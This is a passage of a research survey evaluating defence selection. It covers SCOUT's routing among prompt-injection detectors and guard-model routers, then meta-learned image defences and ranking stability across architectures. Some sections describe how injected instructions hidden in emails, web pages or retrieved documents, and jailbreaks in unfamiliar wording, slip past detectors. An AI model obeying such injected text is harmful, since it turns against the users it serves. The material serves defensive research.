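Zhang and colleagues added two detectors to SCOUT, first DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and then InstructDetector, which uses a language model's internal states. For each, they only had to run the detector on the anchors and provide a short description, with no other changes to SCOUT. With GPT-4o as the judge, missed attacks rose from 16 to 22 after the first addition and to 26 after the second, while false alarms fell from 14 to 13 and then to 10. With both detectors added, SCOUT made 414 correct decisions, two fewer than the judge alone.

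An ideal selector would not lose accuracy when its portfolio grows, because it could always ignore the new detectors. Zhang and colleagues present the changes as different trade-offs between safety and convenience, which is a fair description of the change in false alarms. But their results show only that SCOUT can keep running with the new detectors, and do not show that it can identify when they are useful.

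It is also unclear how new the two detectors were to the predictor. The training set has almost 11 examples per input, so it must have covered more than the eight detectors in the standard portfolio. The extra detectors may have been other embedding classifiers (Zhang and colleagues built seven), or they may have included DistilBERT and InstructDetector. A clear test would leave a detector out of the predictor's training and compare SCOUT's accuracy with and without that detector.

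Changing the judge worked better. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SCOUT again missed fewer attacks than the judge alone (28 compared with 43) but raised more false alarms (18 compared with 14), and overall accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.8%. However, running GPT-4o on every request was more accurate than SCOUT with GPT-5.1.

Newer models have superseded both judges, so the margins are dated. A newer judge would not necessarily do better, since GPT-5.1 was less accurate than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 missed only 5% of attacks but blocked 38.5% of harmless requests. However, a much better judge would remove SCOUT's accuracy advantage. The light detectors made 15 errors on the 194 requests they settled, so with the same routing even a perfect judge would leave SCOUT at 96.7% accuracy. An operator with such a judge would use SCOUT only to save time or money.

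### Results on BIPIA, IPI and IHEval

Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 1,000 requests from each of three other benchmarks without retraining the predictor or changing the threshold. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, web pages, tables and code. IPI puts them in retrieved documents. IHEval tests whether a model obeys the right source when instructions conflict, for example when a user contradicts the system's rules. Zhang and colleagues counted these conflicts as attacks. The published rates are consistent with 500 attacks and 500 benign requests per benchmark, and the counts below assume that split. Each pair gives the count for the judge alone, then for SCOUT.

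| Benchmark and judge | Accuracy, % | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 89.4 → 97.1 | 22 → 13 | 84 → 16 |
| BIPIA, GPT-5.1 | 87.3 → 96.1 | 118 → 29 | 9 → 10 |
| IPI, GPT-4o | 90.3 → 90.1 | 72 → 64 | 25 → 35 |
| IPI, GPT-5.1 | 94.0 → 94.4 | 60 → 43 | 0 → 13 |
| IHEval, GPT-4o | 80.9 → 84.4 | 4 → 69 | 187 → 87 |
| IHEval, GPT-5.1 | 88.1 → 86.1 | 26 → 21 | 93 → 118 |

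The large gains are all on BIPIA, which is the least independent test. BIPIA supplied training data for five of the light detectors in the standard portfolio and for both added ones, and the predictor's training examples also included parts of it. DeBERTa alone had 93.2% accuracy on BIPIA, higher than either judge, but only 81.2% on IPI and 50.9% on IHEval. An operator with records from BIPIA could have used DeBERTa alone on that benchmark, and SCOUT beats that choice by about 4 points.

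Zhang and colleagues checked for copied data by comparing SCOUT-450 with the 13,100 inputs used to train the predictor and detectors or serve as anchors. They found no exact matches and two near-duplicates, defined as pairs sharing at least 95% of their words. They also removed overlaps from the BIPIA requests but give no comparable counts. Removing copies does not make BIPIA a new source, however. Its attacks are built from a fixed set of types, so the same injected sentence could appear in a training email and an otherwise very different test email. Under the six kinds of novelty, BIPIA is therefore a test on new inputs but not on a new dataset.

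SCOUT was built without data from IPI or IHEval, so both are held-out benchmarks. SCOUT was more accurate than the judge in two of the four comparisons and less accurate in the other two. On IPI, it missed fewer attacks and raised more false alarms with both judges, as on SCOUT-450. But on IHEval with GPT-4o, it missed 65 more attacks and raised 100 fewer false alarms, so users cannot count on SCOUT to miss fewer attacks on a new benchmark.

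SCOUT's trained predictor mostly saved judge calls on IPI, but on IHEval, an unfamiliar benchmark, it also improved accuracy. With GPT-4o as the judge, the nearest-neighbour predictor had 77.4% accuracy on IHEval, 7 points less than SCOUT and also less than the judge alone. The small network was about as accurate as nearest neighbours. On IPI, the accuracies of all three predictors were within 0.6 points of each other, but SCOUT sent 58% of requests to the judge, compared with 81% for nearest neighbours and 70% for the network.

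Some of SCOUT's reported time savings are hard to explain. On BIPIA with GPT-4o, SCOUT sent 36% of the 1,000 requests to a judge that took 1.65 seconds on average. Those calls should take about 595 seconds, but the reported total is 309 seconds. On IHEval, the judge calls should take about 660 seconds, but the reported total is 524 seconds. The judge may have been unusually fast on the requests it received, or the figures may come from different runs. The IPI figures are consistent and give a saving of 39% with GPT-4o.

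These tests also used a larger portfolio than the main experiment, with both added detectors. Zhang and colleagues write that the rule "automatically selects an effective detector combination per benchmark". The tests are fair if this means only that the predictor filters detectors for each request, but the results would be too favourable if anyone used a benchmark's labels to choose the combination. None of the tests includes an attacker who adapts to the selector.

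### Routers among guard models

Guard models look for harmful requests and answers in general, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to choose between a small guard with about one billion parameters and a larger one with eight billion. They ran both guards on labelled conversations and marked the cases where the small one was wrong and the large one was right. The router, a small neural network, learned to recognise those cases from the internal state the small guard had already computed.

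On WildGuardMix, the dataset that supplied the training examples, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large guard 0.71. A perfect router, or oracle, scored 0.81 while using the large guard for only 5% of cases. SafeRoute fell well short of the oracle. According to Lee and colleagues, it performed about as well as the large guard, the best single defence, but took less time.

SafeRoute's choices carried over reasonably well. Lee and colleagues again used F1 to measure how accurately it identified the cases that needed the large guard. It averaged 0.52 on two versions of the WildGuardMix test data and 0.48 on four datasets it wasn't trained on. A simple rule that used the large guard whenever the small one was unsure scored 0.37 on those four. When the researchers trained a new router for a different large guard, the drop was larger, from 0.61 to 0.48. On one of the four datasets,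 OpenAI Moderation, the simple rule beat SafeRoute with both large guards.

The router overfitted severely when Lee and colleagues replaced the small guard's internal state with a summary from a separate text encoder. The guard's internal state can contain signs of its own uncertainty, which a separate encoder's description of the text lacks. This may be why SafeRoute transferred better than routers that rely on similar past inputs. But SafeRoute has no information about what the large guard will get right, which Lee and colleagues name as a limit on how well it generalises.

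A later system, RouteGuard, routes conversations by topic. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 conversations and trained five specialist guards, for threats such as cyberattacks and physical harm. RouteGuard, itself a fine-tuned guard model, sends each conversation to one or more specialists, or to none if it looks safe. The researchers held out two whole datasets, so this is a proper held-out-group test.

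On familiar data, RouteGuard detected unsafe conversations about as well as the best single guard, with an F1 of 91.5% against 91.4%. On the held-out datasets it scored 66.3%, and the best single guard, a version of Llama Guard, scored 66.1%. But an operator could not have known to choose Llama Guard, because Qwen3Guard-4B had the best score on familiar data. Qwen3Guard-4B is therefore the fairer baseline, and it scored 46.4% on the held-out datasets, 20 points below RouteGuard. However, the single guards were within about 2 points of each other on familiar data, so choosing Qwen3Guard-4B was close to arbitrary, and a different choice could have removed the gain. RouteGuard had a clearer advantage at naming the type of harm, where it scored 53% against 46% for Llama Guard.

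Mo and colleagues also tried simpler routers with the same specialists. A nearest-neighbour router's F1 for unsafe conversations fell from 71% on familiar data to 29% on the held-out datasets, and the F1 of three other routers fell from 80–82% to 51–54%. RouteGuard can add a specialist without retraining the others, but its router needs an update on 20% of the data from all topics. SCOUT avoids this step, but not every member added to it helped.

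Routing can also fail when a lightweight model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a cascade with fixed rules in which a word-frequency classifier labels a prompt when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the prompt to a neural network. On jailbreaks from five held-out sources, the classifier labelled 72% of the attacks benign with high confidence, so the network never received them. The classifier gave almost no weight to words absent from its training data and in effect treated unfamiliar wording as safe. On familiar jailbreaks disguised with misspellings and invisible characters, the ranking reversed, and one of the lightweight classifiers beat a much larger language model by more than 26 points of F1.

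*False Floors* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a cascade chooses between a cheap model and a safer fallback to answer risky requests. Only 16 of 96 cascades led to less harm on held-out data than a mixture of fixed models, chosen on training data, at the same planned budget. Of these 16, 13 also stayed useful enough, and 12 of those 13 were different thresholds on a single model.

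## Do defences that are themselves meta-learned transfer to new models, data and attacks?

Meta-learned defences, which learn their training rule, starting weights or internal representation from many tasks, transfer in part. Three of the four main studies, from 2019 to 2024, withheld some attacks from training. In all three, the meta-learned defence beat ordinary training on the withheld attacks, but in two it first received examples of each new attack. Only one study moved a trained defence to another dataset or another protected model. Many tests used attacks computed against a model other than the finished defence, which usually makes the attacks weaker. A selector has to predict a ranking of defences, and none of the four studies tested whether this can be done.

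### Learning across tasks

Meta-learning splits training into many small tasks. For a defence, the tasks usually differ in the attack, so one task might be to classify images altered by PGD and the next to classify images altered by DeepFool. Each task *i* has a support set *S*ᵢ, on which the model adapts, and a query set *Q*ᵢ, which measures how well the adapted model does. The best-known method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for starting weights *θ* that work well after a short adaptation. Within a task, the model takes a step on the support set:

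*θ*ᵢ′ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *S*ᵢ)

Here *L*(*θ*; *S*ᵢ) is the loss, a measure of the errors that a model with weights *θ* makes on *S*ᵢ. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *α* sets the size of the step. Across tasks, training minimises the total loss of the adapted models on their query sets:

min over *θ* of Σᵢ *L*(*θ*ᵢ′; *Q*ᵢ)

It does this by repeatedly subtracting *β* times the gradient of that sum from *θ*, where *β* is a second step size.

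An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its loss is *θ*² under one attack and 4(*θ* − 10)² under another. Training on both attacks at once leads to *θ* = 8, where the two losses total 80. If the model then takes one gradient step for whichever attack it faces, with *α* = 0.1, the total falls to 41.6. The two-level objective instead leads to *θ* = 2, where the total is 260, but one step reduces it to 12.8 because the weight adapts much faster to the second attack than to the first. So a model trained this way can perform poorly until it has adapted, and adapting takes labelled examples of the new attack.

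### What the four defences learn

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, learn the training rule itself. An ordinary optimiser changes each weight by a small multiple of its gradient. They replace this rule with a small recurrent network *m*, which has its own weights *φ* and a memory *h* of earlier gradients:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *m*(∇ₜ, *h*ₜ; *φ*)

Here *t* counts the training steps. The researchers fit *φ* while the optimiser trains a model on clean and adversarial images. They hope the same optimiser will then make another model robust using clean images alone, which would remove the need to generate attacks.

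*MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) learns starting weights for a detector that separates real images from adversarial ones. For each training task, a copy of the main network takes 12 gradient steps on the support set. The combined query-set gradients from 30 tasks then update the main network. To adapt to a new attack, the detector takes 20 more steps on as few as one real and one adversarial image.

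*MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a benchmark and a method, Meta-AT, that applies the same idea to the classifier. Each task's support set contains clean images and examples of five attacks, and its query set contains clean images and examples of one of those five. The stated objective also includes finding the worst-case change to each image for the adapted model, but the training algorithm omits this step and uses stored attack examples.

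Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the defender has no examples of a new attack, so their defence (MID) does not adapt after training. They train on four attacks: PGD and MIM, each in an untargeted version and in a targeted one, which tries to produce a particular wrong answer. In each round, the model takes a trial step on three of the attacks, and the researchers measure its loss on the fourth. They then update the original weights to reduce

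*L*(*θ*; *K*) + *L*(*θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *K*); *W*)

where *K* contains images under the three attacks and *W* contains images under the withheld one. For a small step, the second term is roughly

*L*(*θ*; *W*) − *α* ∇*L*(*θ*; *W*) · ∇*L*(*θ*; *K*)

The product of the two gradients is large when they point the same way, so training favours weights for which a step that helps against some attacks also helps against another. MID adds a form of distillation that trains a student network to give an attacked image the same internal features that a fixed teacher network gives the clean original.

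### New models and datasets

*Learning to Learn from Mistakes* trains two optimisers but does not test either on the other's network or dataset. Serban and colleagues trained one for a network with 20 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the other for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. They tested each optimiser on the same network design, using the half of the training images that it had not learned from. They note that learned optimisers fail to carry over to noticeably different architectures, or even to networks with a different activation function. The abstract describes the learned optimiser as consistent across architectures and datasets, but this means only that the method worked in both settings.

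Even in familiar settings, the evidence is limited. On attacked images, models trained by the learned optimiser had about the same loss as models trained with ADAM, a standard optimiser, and sometimes a lower one. The paper reports loss curves but no accuracies, and the MNIST curves cover only 100 steps of 128 images, less than half a pass through the data. It is also unclear whether the new models trained only on clean images, as the main text describes, because a figure caption mentions both clean and adversarial data. If they did train on attacked images, the results would not show that the optimiser itself transferred any robustness.

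Of the four defences, only MetaAdvDet was tested by its developers in a new setting without full retraining. The table compares it with an identical network that was trained in the ordinary way on balanced data and then adapted to the same few examples. The scores are F1 with real images as the positive class. A detector that labelled every image as real would score 0.667 if half the test images were real, as in training.

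| What was new | MetaAdvDet, 1 example per class | MetaAdvDet, 5 examples | Ordinary training, 1 example | Ordinary training, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, CIFAR-10 | 0.685 | 0.791 | 0.536 | 0.643 |
| Attacks, MNIST | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| Attacked classifier, four-layer network to ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.723 | 0.779 |
| Attacked classifier, ResNet-10 to four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
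| Dataset, MNIST to Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.813 |
| Dataset, Fashion-MNIST to MNIST | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.977 |

The detector performed fairly well when the classifier under attack had a new design, and better than it did against new attacks on the same photos. However, its training had included every attack type used in the tests with new classifiers and datasets, and the detector's own design never changed. The datasets were also similar in format, since MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) both contain 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. For transfer in one direction between them, ordinary training did almost as well as meta-learning.

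Peng and colleagues generated new attacks on a second architecture, AlexNet, and trained their defence again. They present the result as evidence that the defence transfers, but this too is a repetition of the experiment. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) comes closer to training for new models. It trains a classifier to identify how a radio signal is modulated, and each training task pairs an attack method with a different substitute model, the stand-in on which an attacker prepares examples. Both vary during training, though the classifier still needs a few samples of a new attack before it can adapt. *Meta-FC* (2026) applies the same idea to image watermarks that have to survive various distortions.

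### New attacks

To separate the training attacks from the test attacks, Ma and colleagues first grouped those they considered similar. They trained on nine, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and tested on five others. The split is imperfect because one test attack, ElasticNet, extends Carlini–Wagner. But two others work quite differently from the training attacks. One shifts pixel positions slightly, and the other turns the image into its negative.

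Surprisingly, the shifted images and the negatives were among the easier attacks to detect. With five examples per class, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 0.920 for the shifted images and 0.855 for the negatives, but only 0.735 for NewtonFool, which makes small changes by following the model's gradient. A large, distinctive change is probably easier to learn from a few examples. The useful gains on CIFAR-10 came with five examples per class. With one, the average F1 score over the five attacks was 0.685, hardly better than calling every image real.

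Peng and colleagues ran 30 attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier and kept those that worked well enough, which were 22 on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10. The attacks are less varied than their number suggests, since 13 of the 30 are versions of FGSM or PGD. The researchers measured the defence success rate, which is how much of the accuracy lost to an attack the defence restores, as a percentage. On CIFAR-10, Meta-AT averaged 90.7% against known attacks and 73.0% against new ones, compared with 79.8% and 62.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

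Both methods therefore lost about 17 points when the attacks were new. Meta-AT's lead was 11 points on known attacks and 10 on new ones, so it was better throughout but showed no sign of generalising better. On MNIST, its lead was 3 points on known attacks and 4 on new ones. The reported average of 101.4% for known MNIST attacks can't be quite right, because by the paper's formula it would require an accuracy of 100.2%. Meta-AT also had an advantage on the new attacks, because Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it, but not adversarial training, on examples of them. By contrast, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned all the detectors in their comparison.

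The paper's main measure exaggerates the difference. It multiplies the success rate by *e*^(−*t*), where *t* is the operating time in hours. For Meta-AT, *t* includes the one or two minutes of adaptation but not the meta-training. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, *t* is the full 2.7 hours of training, which reduces a success rate of 62.7% to about 4%. The comparison is sensible for someone who already has a meta-trained model and must respond quickly to a new attack, but it is little help in judging which method protects better.

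MID had no examples of the new attacks, so its test was harder in that respect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested it on FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner, JSMA (which changes only a few pixels) and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 57.0% over the eight versions of these attacks, compared with 53.4% for adversarial training. MID combines several techniques, but the researchers also trained on the same attacks with and without the meta-learning step. The step raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points against six of seven new attacks, and from 42% to 65% against the other, the targeted version of Carlini–Wagner. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 1 to 2 points on each of the three datasets in this comparison.

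Most of the new attacks used to test MID resemble its training attacks, since FGSM, BIM and much of AutoAttack follow the gradient as PGD does. Less similar attacks lowered accuracy more. On MNIST, MID's accuracy was 59% under JSMA and at least 93% under every other attack in the main test. On CIFAR-10, AdvDrop, which removes detail from an image instead of adding noise, reduced accuracy to 16% for MID and 13% for adversarial training.

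Even a small change in the training attacks could sharply reduce accuracy. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues left out the targeted versions of PGD and MIM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under targeted PGD fell from 66% to 25%, although the model had still trained on untargeted PGD. On MNIST, the same change lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Adding FGSM and BIM to the training attacks raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack only slightly, from 53.3% to 54.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 64.5% to 58.4%.

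### How strong the attacks were

Peng and colleagues generated their attack examples once, on the undefended classifier, kept those that fooled it, and tested every defence on those same images. An attacker with access to the defended model could compute new examples for it, so the published success rates are best read as results against an attacker who has only the undefended one. Reusing stored examples also weakens the adversarial-training baseline, which apparently was trained on them instead of on fresh ones.

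MID's results seem to have the same problem. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 69.9% under untargeted PGD but only 64.5% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack on the defended model cannot raise its accuracy. Single-step FGSM also did far more damage than PGD, reducing accuracy to 41.6%. Both results would make sense if the attacks had been computed on another model, and the paper mentions fixed test attacks generated on the teacher network. But it also describes the white-box tests, in which the attacker has full access, as direct attacks on the target model, so the procedure is unclear.

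The stated attack strength adds to the doubt. The paper gives a default maximum of *ε* = 0.3, which would let an attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. If that applied to CIFAR-10, 53% accuracy under AutoAttack would be extraordinary for a model that gets only 64% of clean images right. The small gain from meta-learning may still be real, because the versions with and without it were given the same kind of test, but it may not hold against an attacker who targets MID itself.

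Ma and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the detector by joining the classifier and detector into one model and attacking both together, using Carlini–Wagner and an iterative version of FGSM. The detector adapted to a few of the resulting examples before the test. Its F1 score was 0.92 or higher on MNIST, but between 0.55 and 0.63 on CIFAR-10, below the 0.667 that a detector would get by calling every image real. Even this test favours the defence, because the attacker targeted the detector before it adapted and had no chance to respond afterwards.

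Serban and colleagues tested with FGSM and PGD (seven steps on CIFAR-10), but not with an attack designed to exploit the learned optimiser. No study found for this report re-evaluates any of the four defences with stronger attacks, though such work may exist. For Meta-AT and MID, a basic check would be to generate new PGD and AutoAttack examples against the finished model at increasing values of *ε* and see whether accuracy falls steadily.

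## Do defences keep their ranking when the architecture or the dataset changes?

The best defence sometimes changes with the architecture, but in the largest comparison we found, it changed too rarely for selection to help much. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, beat the classic form on 34 of 40 image networks. Choosing the better of the two for each network would have raised average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over always using TRADES. There is less evidence about datasets, because most benchmarks rank finished models instead of testing the same defences on several datasets. We found no study that tests a selector on a protected model whose architecture was missing from the selector's training history.

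### When a changing ranking helps

Selection is useful only if the best defence differs between cases and the selector can predict which one it is from meta-features. If one defence always wins, the operator can use it everywhere. If the winner changes but nothing measurable in advance predicts it, no amount of training history can help.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It checks every pair of defences to see whether both rankings put them in the same order:

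τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose four defences rank ABCD on one dataset and BADC on another. Both rankings put A and B above C and D, so they agree on four of the six pairs. They disagree on A–B and C–D, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Some studies instead use Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the rank numbers. It has the same range but is 0.6 in this example, so values of the two coefficients can't be compared directly.

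Neither coefficient measures the size of the differences between defences. If A beats B by 20 points on one dataset and loses by a tenth of a point on another, always using A loses only that tenth of a point, yet the swap lowers τ as much as a large reversal would. So the gap between the single best defence and the oracle also matters.

### Two training recipes on forty networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares two defences, classic adversarial training and TRADES, on many architectures. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with each defence on six small image datasets, including ones of aircraft, flowers and satellite photos. Classic adversarial training minimises the error on attacked images. TRADES minimises the error on the original images plus β times a measure of how much the attack changes the model's predictions. Both used the same self-tuning version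 of PGD in training, with ε = 4/255. The test images were clean, degraded by common problems such as blur or snow, or attacked with AutoAttack under one of three measures of the perturbation's size.

The next table is calculated from the paper's ranking of all 80 combinations after 50 passes through the training data. Each percentage is an average over the six datasets and five test conditions.

| Network type | Networks | TRADES ahead on | Always TRADES | Always classic | Oracle |
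|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | 18 | 15 | 36.0 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| Convolutional | 16 | 13 | 46.7 | 39.4 | 47.6 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 6 | 48.3 | 32.9 | 48.3 |
| All | 40 | 34 | 42.1 | 33.6 | 42.7 |

Even a perfect selector would barely beat TRADES, because where classic training won, it usually won by little. The average τ over all pairs of networks is 0.48, which might suggest a larger possible gain. The paper also ranks the combinations by Borda score, which adds up ranks instead of accuracies. By that score, TRADES was ahead on 31 networks.

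The researchers conclude that the two recipes do about equally well on attention-based networks, while convolutional and hybrid networks benefit more from TRADES. Their ranking supports this only for hybrids, because TRADES led by about 7 points on both attention-based and convolutional networks.

A narrower distinction, between ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional design) and the other convolutional networks, looks more useful. TRADES did better on all 11 versions of ConvNeXt, by an average of 11.5 points. On the other five convolutional networks, classic training was 2 points better on average. Using classic training for those five and TRADES for everything else would close about 43% of the gap to the oracle. However, this rule is based on the same results used to evaluate it, so it would have to be tested on other networks.

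The paper also suggests that a network pretrained with one adversarial recipe does better when fine-tuned with the other. Among the adversarially pretrained networks, the top one on five of the six datasets had switched recipes. But all five had classic pretraining, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. TRADES did better on four of those five networks and on 30 of the other 35, so these results give no sign that the choice should depend on the type of pretraining.

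Shorter training made the rankings much less stable. After 5 passes instead of 50, TRADES was ahead on only 26 of the 40 networks, and the better recipe differed from the 50-pass result on 12. Average accuracy was only 11% with TRADES and 6% with classic training, so many of these comparisons are between models that had hardly learned the task. Still, a selector trained on results from short runs could learn to choose the wrong recipe.

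The results may also depend on tuning. The researchers kept β at 1, because classic training has no equivalent setting to adjust, and gave every combination 140 minutes of tuning. Large networks completed fewer trials in that time than small ones, so some of the apparent differences between architectures may come from how well the researchers could tune each one.

### Leaderboards for different datasets

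Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench* as a standard test of image classifiers under AutoAttack. It has leaderboards for different datasets, so it might help show whether rankings carry over between them. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 38 for CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and 30 for ImageNet (larger photos in 1,000 classes). Another 20 have CIFAR-10 results under a limit on the overall change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

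Each entry on these leaderboards combines a training recipe with a particular network and set of training data, so the leaderboards do not form a performance matrix. For example, one of the top CIFAR-100 models is a very large network trained on 50 million extra synthetic images. If its recipe ranked lower on ImageNet, the cause could be the recipe, the network or the extra data. To test whether rankings carry over, researchers would need to run the same recipes on every dataset, with comparable networks and amounts of data.

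The order can also depend on the attack. RobustBench lists that CIFAR-100 model with and without MeanSparse, an operation that filters out small variations in a network's internal values. The MeanSparse version is ahead under AutoAttack, with 44.8% accuracy against 42.7%, but slightly behind under the most damaging attack known for each model, with 42.3% against 42.7%. A selector trained on the AutoAttack scores would favour MeanSparse. Another model with MeanSparse leads on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's data, at 75.3%, but this is also an AutoAttack score.

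Bunzel's figures do allow a rough comparison between adversarial training and no defence. He matched almost every robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and calculated how much clean accuracy adversarial training costs. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training is worthwhile when the share of attacked images exceeds

clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + accuracy under attack)

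The last column of this table applies the formula to his averages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy lost, points | Accuracy under AutoAttack, % | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 53.4 | 12% |
| ImageNet | 8.5 | 46.7 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.5 | 32.1 | 35% |

If a fifth of all images were attacked, the average robust model would be better than no defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-100. So the ranking changes with the dataset, for a reason that an operator can measure. But the averages include models from as early as 2018. The smallest loss of clean accuracy for any CIFAR-100 model was 6.9 points, so a good recent model could break even at a much smaller share of attacked images.

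Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to larger images. They attacked an undefended network and tried to detect the altered images from their frequency content. When ImageNet photos were reduced to 32 pixels a side, a detector that used only the images missed 11% of those altered by AutoAttack. At 64 pixels, it missed 4%. It missed about half of those altered by DeepFool at both sizes. This is evidence that image size affects how easy an attack is to detect. However, Lorenz and colleagues did not test any of RobustBench's defended models on other data, so their results do not show whether the leaderboard order would change.

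Their results allow a comparison of four detectors. Two used only the images and two used the network's internal values, with one logistic regression and one random forest in each pair. Under AutoAttack, their F1 scores ranged from 92% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to nearly 100% on the 32-pixel ImageNet photos. The order was the same on both datasets except for a tie for first place on ImageNet, so τ is 5/6, or 0.83. The two detectors that used the internal values scored highest on both datasets, so a selector would add little.

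A high rank correlation can also be misleading, because detectors can keep their order even when none of them works. On CIFAR-10, the same four detectors ranked in the same order under DeepFool as under AutoAttack (τ = 1), but their F1 scores fell to between 48% and 54% under DeepFool, about what random guessing would achieve, so none of the four would have helped against it.

### Rankings of networks, with and without adversarial training

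In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested all 6,466 small image networks in a family whose designs differ in which operation, such as a convolution or a direct connection, links each pair of points in a repeated block. They attacked the networks, which had been trained without any defence, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. Accuracy under attack depended heavily on design. Among 408 networks of the same size, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%.

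These robustness rankings mostly did not carry over between datasets. Kendall's correlation was positive for FGSM but near zero or negative for the stronger attacks. One likely reason is that strong attacks defeat nearly all undefended networks, so the ranking of those networks is largely noise.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained all 6,466 designs three times on each of the same three datasets. After this training, the designs ranked much the same on all three datasets. But an undefended network's rank under PGD on CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to the same design's rank after adversarial training (Spearman correlation 0.38).

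An undefended network's accuracy on clean images was a far better guide to its accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the two. The correlation was weaker among the best designs, but the differences between those designs were small. One search that used only clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under the strongest PGD test, compared with 48.2% for the design with the best average robustness.

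These studies rank architectures under a given defence, so they cannot show whether TRADES, for example, would beat distillation on a new network. They are more relevant to ReLATE+, which chooses among undefended architectures. Jung and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that such results carry over under strong attacks, though time-series networks may behave differently. The results do carry over after adversarial training, but a fixed choice would then probably do about as well as learned selection.

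Jung and colleagues also looked for ways to predict robustness with little compute, which could serve as meta-features. Two measures of how sharply a network's output or error responds to small input changes predicted the robustness ranking well when the attack was weak. At larger values of ε, they no longer predicted it well, especially for the self-tuning version of PGD.

### Rankings under different attacks

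Rankings of undefended networks also varied with the attack. Jung and colleagues found that rankings agreed more closely between two strengths of the same attack than between different attacks. For natural image corruptions such as fog, noise or blur, the rankings were mostly uncorrelated.

The fine-tuned networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ranked more consistently. The Spearman correlation between the five test conditions averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.68 on pet photos to 0.85 on cars. The paper averages the absolute values, so a reversed ranking would also count as agreement. The average also covers all 80 combinations of network and recipe, and some networks did well under every condition whichever recipe they used. The correlation could therefore be high even if the better recipe for a given network often changed between conditions.

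*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, with separate leaderboards for average and worst-case results. These rankings can easily disagree. If one defence keeps 70% accuracy against one attack and 10% against another, while a second keeps 40% and 30%, the first has the better average and the second the better worst case. A selector trained on averages could therefore choose a defence with a serious weakness, so it has to be trained on the measure that fits the operator's risk.

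### A protected model that the selector has never seen

None of the studies found for this report tests a selector by holding out a protected architecture from its training data. SAGE's history covers only one network design, so it contains no information about how architecture affects the choice of defence. ReLATE+ selects among architectures, so a new one would be an addition to its portfolio rather than a new case to protect. Ma and colleagues tested MetaAdvDet with a new classifier design, but MetaAdvDet is not a selector.

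SCOUT's experiments with a different judge and with added detectors change the portfolio, not the protected model, which is the assistant that reads the text afterwards. A new detector adds a column to the performance matrix, which Zhang and colleagues could fill in before SCOUT had to choose, but a new protected architecture adds a row in which the result of every defence is unknown.

How much results change with a new model depends on the defence. A detector that reads only the incoming text gives the same verdict whichever assistant it protects, although an attack it misses may succeed against one assistant and fail against another. Adversarial training changes the protected model itself, so its results may differ completely on another architecture. Successful selection with a new judge is therefore little evidence that selection will work for training recipes on a new network.

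The results for TRADES and classic training allow a rough version of the missing test. The 40 networks come from 19 architectures, some with several kinds of pretraining. The test removes all the results for one architecture at a time. A simple selector, with network type and size as its meta-features, then chooses the recipe with the higher average accuracy on the remaining architectures of the same type and size. If there are none, it chooses TRADES.

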